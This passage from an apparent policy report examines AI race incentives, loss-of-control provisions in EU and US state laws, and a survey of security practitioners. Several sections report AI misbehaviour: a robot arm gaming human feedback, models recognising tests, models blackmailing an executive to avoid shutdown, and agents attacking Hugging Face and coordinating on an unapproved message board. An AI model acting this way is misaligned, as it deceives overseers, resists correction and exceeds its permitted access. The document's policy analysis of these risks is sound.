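| Cooperation brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hold back if the rival is more than 33 per cent likely to |
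| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Hold back if the rival is more than 11 per cent likely to |

The percentages come from comparing average payoffs. In the version with cooperation, if the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so the two are equal when *q* is one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of their numbers, so the exact thresholds mean little.

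The order of these values is enough to show what the argument depends on. Their case that racing is dangerous lowers the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, which does not change the best choice because 1 still beats the 0 for holding back alone. The danger would change that choice only if a two-sided race were worse than living under the rival's power. They grant in a footnote that it may be, since a race could end in human extinction, but they do not build on the point. Their doubts about whether a lead would bring domination lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but a government with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would still do better by racing.

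Their conclusion therefore depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They justify this mainly by the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and rules that each side can verify, but do not estimate how likely such cooperation is. If cooperation failed, the value would fall back to 3 and racing would again be the safer choice.

A state that races alone still risks losing control, so its payoff should also fall. If that payoff is 2 and mutual restraint is still worth 3, a government should hold back whenever the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman include this danger, which is why their version needs so little trust in the rival. It differs from the first section's example only in how much a country's own racing harms it, compared with the value of a lead.

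The argument is weaker against officials who expect no sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman note that American policy mostly aims at a general technological lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence. An official who expects gradual progress can consistently want such a lead, but cannot also claim that whoever gets there first wins permanently. Trump's remark to the United Nations comes close to that claim, so the argument applies to him if he meant it.

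Governments would also need to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be fairly easy, because such a project would need the largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. That is doubtful if the companies that might build superintelligence also sell general models to the public. They concede that the civilian and military uses of general AI are nearly impossible to separate, and that training spread over many sites would make control harder. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. Unlike MAIM, their argument gives a government its own reason to restrain its developers, if they are right about the dangers and the government has some confidence that its rival will do the same.

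Rendall and colleagues, writing after the agent breaches of summer 2026, see three risks in an AI race: America could lose, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of AI. They also argue that the race may not have begun. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and they take Washington's approval of H200 sales as a sign that America is not consistently racing either. If so, American talk of a race could provoke one. However, China's public statements are weak evidence about secret projects, and Beijing has put developing AI ahead of caution.

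The most practical suggestion in these proposals is to share safety research with rivals. No state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a government that found a reliable way to align AI would have reason to share it, even without a treaty. Fear of a rival's accident can motivate this sharing without any hostility toward the rival, and sharing requires less trust than a slowdown. But it places no limit on domestic developers, and a government anxious about its lead would still hesitate to share methods that also make models more capable.

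### A fault in one's own systems

Armed forces may first encounter the problem in their own equipment. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, examines this possibility. Unreliable software has killed military personnel before. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let a Scud missile through, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers can trace such faults through rules that people wrote, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data and has no such rules to inspect.

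Misalignment is worse than ordinary unreliability because making a system more capable helps if it is merely clumsy but can make it more harmful if it has the wrong aim. In one experiment, a robot arm trained with human feedback to grasp objects learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. A targeting system with a similar fault could do well in trials and fail in a war, where the enemy tries to create conditions that nobody tested.

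Testing is becoming less dependable too. On some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. CNAS warns that if the government refused to buy any model whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, developers might train models to hide that reasoning, and the government would lose a useful warning.

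Security agencies also plan for insiders, trusted members who turn against them. Because vetting may miss people, agencies limit what each employee can access, record what employees do and require two people for the most dangerous acts. They could treat an AI agent on a classified network the same way. CNAS describes misbehaviour much like an insider's. A model might store passwords for later use, keep a foothold on outside systems or leak information because it judged that to be right. In tests that Anthropic researchers published in June 2025, models with access to a fictional company's email regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics reasonably called the scenario unrealistic, as CNAS acknowledges.

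Governments can treat a model as an insider threat without a foreign enemy, and existing agencies already know how to do much of the work. But agencies also deter human insiders with the threat of prison and vet them by their life histories, and neither method works on a model. Requiring two copies of a model to agree before a dangerous act adds little protection, because both may share the same flaw. The approach also protects organisations that use models, whereas the breaches of summer 2026 began in tests at the companies that build them, so developers would have to treat their own agents with the same suspicion during training and testing.

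Neither the insider approach nor the faulty-weapon approach limits what a company may train, but both could delay the use of models in sensitive work and fund better control methods. CNAS expects trust to replace ability as the main obstacle to military use as models improve, so control methods that made models more trustworthy would let armed forces adopt AI faster. An agency that refused to deploy models it could not trust might still push developers to be more cautious, because they want the sales. But in its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons is consistent with that view.

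## Loss of control in the laws of the EU and US states

The European Union and the American states have less reason than the Pentagon to put speed ahead of control, since the EU is well behind in the AI race and no state conducts foreign policy. If a government's position in the rivalry shapes its priorities, they should be more willing than Washington to act on loss of control, and they have been. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that cover it.

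California is the most useful of the four for distinguishing between the explanations. The EU, New York and Illinois are home to few large AI developers, so political convenience and weak industry lobbying both predict that they will act. California has no rival state to beat, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. It should be free to restrain developers if rivalry is what stops governments from doing so, but should do less if the obstacle is industry.

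### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose faults could harm health, safety or society on a large scale. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The preamble lists problems of control as a possible source of systemic risk, but the binding articles refer only to systemic risk in general. Since August 2025, companies that provide such models have had to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

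Independent experts appointed by the European Commission worked out the details in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD.

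Signatories to the EU's code of practice must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to CSET, a Georgetown research centre, they must reduce any unacceptable risk and repeat the assessment until all the risks are acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says they go through this process for each major decision, including large training runs and releases. Before a model goes on the market, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

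Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a company to withdraw a model from the European market and to fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot stop an American company from training the model or selling it elsewhere. The Code commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for that.

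### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that began with California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

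- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Only the first is plainly misuse. The second covers both an agent that a criminal has released and one that attacks without being told to, and the third is loss of control. Trump's order of June 2026, by contrast, dealt only with hacking.

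All three laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models that circumvent oversight inside the company. They must also report on catastrophic risks when they release a model. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of any risk assessments of their internal use of models. No federal rule requires anything similar.

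| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two or five days for the cases above | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | No | Yes |
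| Highest penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, in the EU | No | No | No |

In all three states a company has 24 hours to warn the authorities if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception that a model uses to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the agents injured nobody, and lawyers could argue over whether their unapproved message board amounted to deceiving OpenAI. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's models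 submitted almost certainly fell outside the definition. The EU's category of a serious cybersecurity breach seems to fit the Hugging Face attack better, although it is less clear how the Act treats a model still being tested.

None of the states can halt a model, but they can influence releases indirectly by fining a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company that had promised not to release a model that could copy itself would be in violation if it released one. However, the company wrote the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the fines.

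New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains almost the same clause.

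Illinois went furthest in checking that developers comply. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with sensitive parts removed, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass. The law firm Akerman compares the arrangement to securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves the public to judge them. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

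### The stricter bills that governors stopped

Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed stronger bills. *AISN #63*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of what people used them for.

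The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar bar on release. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists injunctions (court orders to stop doing something) among its remedies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She had objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new version, which closely follows SB 53 according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), drops the bar on release and the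 injunctions.

Hochul had a point, because there is no agreed test for when the risk of losing control of a model is unreasonable, and a company could not know in advance whether a court would accept its judgement. But a legislature that wanted to keep the prohibition could have asked a regulator to define the standard. New York did create an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The law lets this office add reporting requirements but gives it no authority to set a safety standard.

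In both California and New York, the governor removed or blocked the part of the legislation that amounted to restraint, and neither governor had a foreign rival to worry about. Political convenience, in the sense of rivalry with another country, cannot explain Newsom's veto unless he had adopted the federal government's worries as his own. Economic interest is a simpler explanation, since California hosts the developers and their industry supplies the state with jobs and tax revenue. This explanation works less well for Hochul, although New York also wants AI investment and a governor may not want to be stricter than California.

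### Freedom to act or a copied list

The EU and US states may be freer than Washington to write loss of control into law because they do not have to manage the contest with China. The AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. State legislators can vote for a clause about models evading control without military officials asking how it would affect America's lead in AI.

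Lawmakers may instead have taken over lists that developers were already using. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The four risks in the EU's Code are nearly the same. Legislators in California and New York wrote in their acts that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted such frameworks as an industry best practice. On this reading, loss of control is in the laws because it was in the companies' documents, and companies had little reason to object. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315.

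The Code's drafters did not simply copy the companies' lists. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but the drafters still had manipulation on their list three months later. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says they "seesawed" over what to count as systemic risk, and early drafts also covered violations of fundamental rights. People outside the companies also had influence. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53. Biden's order had also described a model that evades human control. By 2025 loss of control was on nearly every list a legislator might have consulted.

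Copying explains the wording of these laws better than the decision to pass them. The officials who wrote Trump's order of June 2026 could have used the same lists, but they left out loss of control. Party may also explain the difference, since Biden and the governors of all three states are Democrats. But SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Most Republican legislators in Illinois therefore accepted a kind of law that a Republican White House had not proposed. That is some evidence for the effect of position, though it is weak because the bill required little that was worth opposing.

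Other governments fit the pattern less well. Britain has no lead to protect but still has no frontier AI law, and China has put its warnings into non-binding guidance. The EU also wants to compete. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Commission plan of April 2025 to "make Europe a global leader in AI", yet the Code published three months later still included loss of control. Having no lead makes it easier for a government to recognise the danger in law, but does not ensure that it will.

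California recognised the danger of losing control of AI and required companies to be open about it, but refused to give anyone the power to stop a model. The federal government also avoided restraint, but it could cite national rivalry as a reason. Since California made a similar choice without that reason, rivalry may matter less to the federal government's choice than its officials suggest. The comparison has limits, because a state that blocked a model would face lawsuits over interstate trade and could expect Congress to intervene. California may therefore have been cautious for legal reasons too.

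### Washington's attempts to override the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, enforced by withholding federal broadband money from states that disobeyed. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the proposal in July by 99 votes to 1. The senators who objected were mostly defending the powers of the states and state laws protecting children and artists, so the vote is little evidence of their views on loss of control. It does show that appealing to the race with China was not enough to win over a Republican Senate.

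Trump then tried to achieve something similar by executive order. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump issued the order. The order told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, Trump argued that American companies could win a race with adversaries only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. But much of the argument was domestic. He complained that companies would have to follow fifty different sets of rules, and that a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms might force models to give false answers.

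The complaint about fifty sets of rules doesn't fit these three laws well, because they define catastrophic risk in the same words. All three also let a company meet the state's incident rules by following equivalent federal ones, once the state has approved them. Illinois will accept a federal system only if it includes independent audits. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress could therefore replace all three with one national law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress should pass similar legislation (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)).

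The remaining argument against these laws is that a country must give up oversight to stay ahead in AI, a belief the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that extra speed gives no lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. His figure could also support the case against regulation, because a country that is barely ahead is the most easily overtaken during a delay. But these laws cause hardly any delay. They mostly require developers to publish plans that the largest of them already publish, to tell officials about serious incidents and, in Illinois, to pay an auditor. The White House could have offered a national version in place of the state laws it wanted to remove.

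## What officials say they believe, and whether convenience shapes belief

The White House has not adopted even those rules against loss of control that would cost little to follow. Its officials may think the danger is small, or they may believe it is serious but dislike what reducing it would require of American companies. Their laws and orders would look much the same either way, so it helps to know what officials say in private, when they have no policy to defend.

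### A survey of American security practitioners

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, put such questions to security practitioners for its AI Risk Barometer project. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports confidential answers from 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July. About 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior National Security Council staff. Most of the others were academics and technical experts.

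| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three threats from AI to US national security | Adversarial misuse, such as biological or cyber weapons (72 per cent chose it); automated disinformation (51); security flaws in AI systems (39); humans gradually ceding agency to AI (39) |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33 per cent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 |
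| Year in which AI reaches human level in all domains | Median best guess 2032; 80 per cent expected it by 2035 |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26 per cent of respondents put it at one in ten or higher |
| Balance between speed and safety in AI development | Balanced, 38 per cent; towards speed, 29; towards safety, 32 |

Misuse came first by a wide margin, and disinformation, which is also mostly misuse, came second. Of the top four items, ceding agency is the closest to loss of control, but it differs slightly because people can hand decisions to an AI system that does exactly what its makers intended.

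Yet few respondents dismissed loss of control. Some 87 per cent put its probability within ten years at 10 per cent or higher. The bar was high, because the question was about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). That is close to the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

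IST has sometimes overstated these results. Its press release gives 33 per cent as the share of respondents who expected a loss of control, but that figure is the median of the probabilities they gave. If a third of a group were certain of something and the rest thought it impossible, for example, the median would be zero. At the launch event, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). A median of one in three does not show that much confidence, and about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 15 per cent or less.

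The foreword to the survey has a similar problem. In it, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Only 56 people gave definite answers about both the risk and the level they would accept. Of those, 34 (61 per cent) put the risk at or above that level, which is less than a third of the full sample.

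### Why misuse could come first without disbelief

A respondent can believe that loss of control is a real risk and still rank misuse above it. Someone might put the chance of losing control within ten years at 33 per cent and the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050 at 4 per cent, both common sorts of answer. Even if loss of control caused every such catastrophe, these answers would imply that no more than about one loss of control in eight kills that many people. Either the respondent expects most losses of control to do limited damage, or they read the question loosely and were thinking of something like a rogue agent on a few servers. In both cases, a biological attack might seem worse to them.

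Misuse may also seem more imminent. Of the 25 people who answered IST's questions on chemical and biological weapons, 33 per cent thought AI already made bioweapons development meaningfully more dangerous, and another 37 per cent expected it to do so within two or three years. This roughly fits the explanation that governments prioritise misuse because there is better evidence for it.

The wording of the question probably also favoured misuse as an answer. Someone who has spent ten years in the Pentagon and is asked about threats to national security will naturally think of adversaries. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the American military's own use of AI, the leading worry, which 62 per cent put in their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control. It ranked above the worry that an adversary's AI would erode American superiority.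 In comments on nuclear weapons, respondents feared an accident, such as a false warning that hurries leaders into a launch, more than a deliberate strike. These people worry about control when asked about their own systems.

Respondents also said there was no framework for turning a warning sign of lost control into a decision. This supports the explanation based on existing agencies, since even an official who put the chance of losing control at one in three would have had no office to send the warning to.

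### How far the survey can be trusted

IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and paid $150 to each person who finished. The researchers acknowledge that people who already thought AI was important were more likely to accept, so the average official may well worry less than these answers suggest. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top of each list. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have given more respectable answers than they would have alone.

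The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, has an interest in the subject. It hosts the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The project's stated subjects included catastrophic loss of control from the beginning, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025). IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. If the funder's interest did affect the survey, it probably raised concern about loss of control, so the finding that misuse ranked first is more trustworthy than the 33 per cent figure for loss of control.

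The survey's timing matters just as much. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the survey was open, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day after the survey closed. Respondents could not have known about the summer's breaches. They had seen the news about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and many had seen Washington cut off two Anthropic models in June, which may have made misuse more vivid to them. Tkeshelashvili is sure that the breaches would have influenced the results. Surveying the same people again would show whether she is right, and would test whether officials' beliefs, and not only their policies, respond to new evidence.

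The answers also do not show what the people now in charge believe. The published figures combine serving officials with former ones, who are no longer responsible for America's position against China. Only about 16 respondents had worked in or for Congress, too few to support conclusions about legislators. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data on the security community. The larger surveys they mention, including one of 2,778 published AI researchers, covered people who study AI rather than those who govern it. Trump has called the fear of AI a hoax, which suggests that those at the top may be less convinced of the danger than the people who write the threat assessments.

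### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

If Trump and his senior officials do doubt the danger, their doubt could still have a political cause. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University proposed in 2014 that people often doubt a problem because they dislike its remedy, which they called solution aversion. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (Duke University, 2014).

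*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, three of them about why American Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. Republicans averaged 82 on a measure of support for free markets, against 59 for Democrats. People who expected climate policies to hurt the economy were also more sceptical about climate change. The causation could run either way, since someone who thinks the problem is invented will see the policies as a waste of money.

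To separate the two, Campbell and Kay ran an experiment that kept the science the same and changed the remedy. When the remedy involved taxes or government regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans agreed that the world would warm as much as scientists forecast, as IFLScience reported. When the remedy was friendly to free markets, 55 per cent agreed. The fourth study looked for the same tendency on the other side of politics, using the subject of crime. Supporters of gun control doubted the problem more when they disliked the proposed remedy.

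A gap of 33 points is large, but it need not come from wishful thinking, because people may also judge the messenger by the remedy. A Republican who reads a forecast attached to a carbon tax may infer that its author is a political opponent and trust the forecast less, which is reasonable when one knows nothing else about the source. If officials are judging the messenger, a warning from a trusted agency should persuade them whatever remedy comes with it, but it should not if they are rejecting warnings to avoid remedies they dislike.

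Related findings have held up poorly in replications by other researchers. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* examined whether conservatives warm to environmental appeals that draw on conservative values. Voit and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered replication and found that such appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Another study had concluded that people who prefer the status quo respond better when environmental protection is presented as protecting their way of life. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (2024) reports a close replication with 567 people that found little support for this.

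Both replications tested the wording of an appeal, not solution aversion. Campbell and Kay varied what the government would do, which matters more to the people who have to live with it. Still, the replications are a reason to expect an effect smaller than 33 points, especially among people who know the subject well.

### What it would mean for officials

If solution aversion affects officials, convenience would shape what they believe, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two guides them. For example, an official who wants to stay ahead of China might hear that loss of control may require a pause, dislike the idea, and come to think the danger is far-fetched. He would be sincere when he said so. He would have no such reason to doubt the danger of misuse by foreign enemies, because he already favours the remedies.

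If convenience shapes officials' beliefs, that would explain conduct that deliberate calculation does not. Officials who privately accepted the danger and avoided only the burdensome remedies would have adopted the easy ones, such as adding tests for evading control to the June 2026 order. Officials who had talked themselves out of believing in the danger would see no need to. But officials whose doubts were sincere and had no political cause would have made the same omissions, and nothing officials say could refute a theory that traces all doubt to hidden motives.

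Convenience can also shape belief in the other direction. People who want to slow AI for other reasons, such as dislike of the companies or fear for jobs, may believe in the danger more readily than the evidence warrants. Campbell and Kay's study of gun control suggests that this kind of bias occurs on both political sides.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give officials the same account of the Hugging Face attack from the same source, tell each one about a randomly chosen remedy, and then ask how likely they think it is that humans will lose control of AI within ten years. Using one source would reduce, though not remove, the chance that officials were reacting to the source rather than the remedy.

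| Remedy named | Belief in the danger if doubt has no link to remedies | If officials dislike any restraint | If officials fear losing ground to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Pause by American developers alone | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Pause that China also observes, with inspections | Same | Lower | Higher |

The last row matters most for judging political convenience, because only rivalry gives officials a reason to oppose a one-sided pause but accept a shared one. If officials opposed any restraint, industry influence or a general dislike of regulation would be a better explanation. A similar test for misuse could present chip controls as the remedy to some officials and limits on American open models to others.

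Neither the AI Risk Barometer nor Campbell and Kay's studies measured this. IST did not vary the remedy between respondents. It mainly described the answers, but it has invited others to work on the data, which would allow a weaker check. If respondents who favoured speed gave lower probabilities of losing control than those who favoured safety, that would be consistent with solution aversion. It would also be consistent with people favouring speed because they see little danger. Campbell and Kay's experiment was designed to remove this ambiguity.

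The full experiment would need many more officials than IST reached. By the usual statistical standards, about 30 people per remedy would be enough to detect a gap as large as 22 against 55 per cent, but detecting a 10-point gap, such as 40 against 50 per cent, would take nearly 400. Comparing just two remedies would then take almost 800 officials, more than twice as many as IST invited.

Even a well-run experiment could miss one form of aversion if it asked officials only how likely the danger was. An official's dislike of a pause may lead him to decide that it would never work, even if he accepts the danger. Scott Kupor, of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, comes close to saying a pause would not work when he argues that adversaries would continue if America stopped. Roughly three-quarters of IST's respondents rated testing and evaluation effective as a protection against catastrophe, the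 highest share for any measure, while 44 per cent said the same of international coordination, the lowest. These doubts about coordination may be justified, since methods for verifying a shared slowdown are at an early stage.
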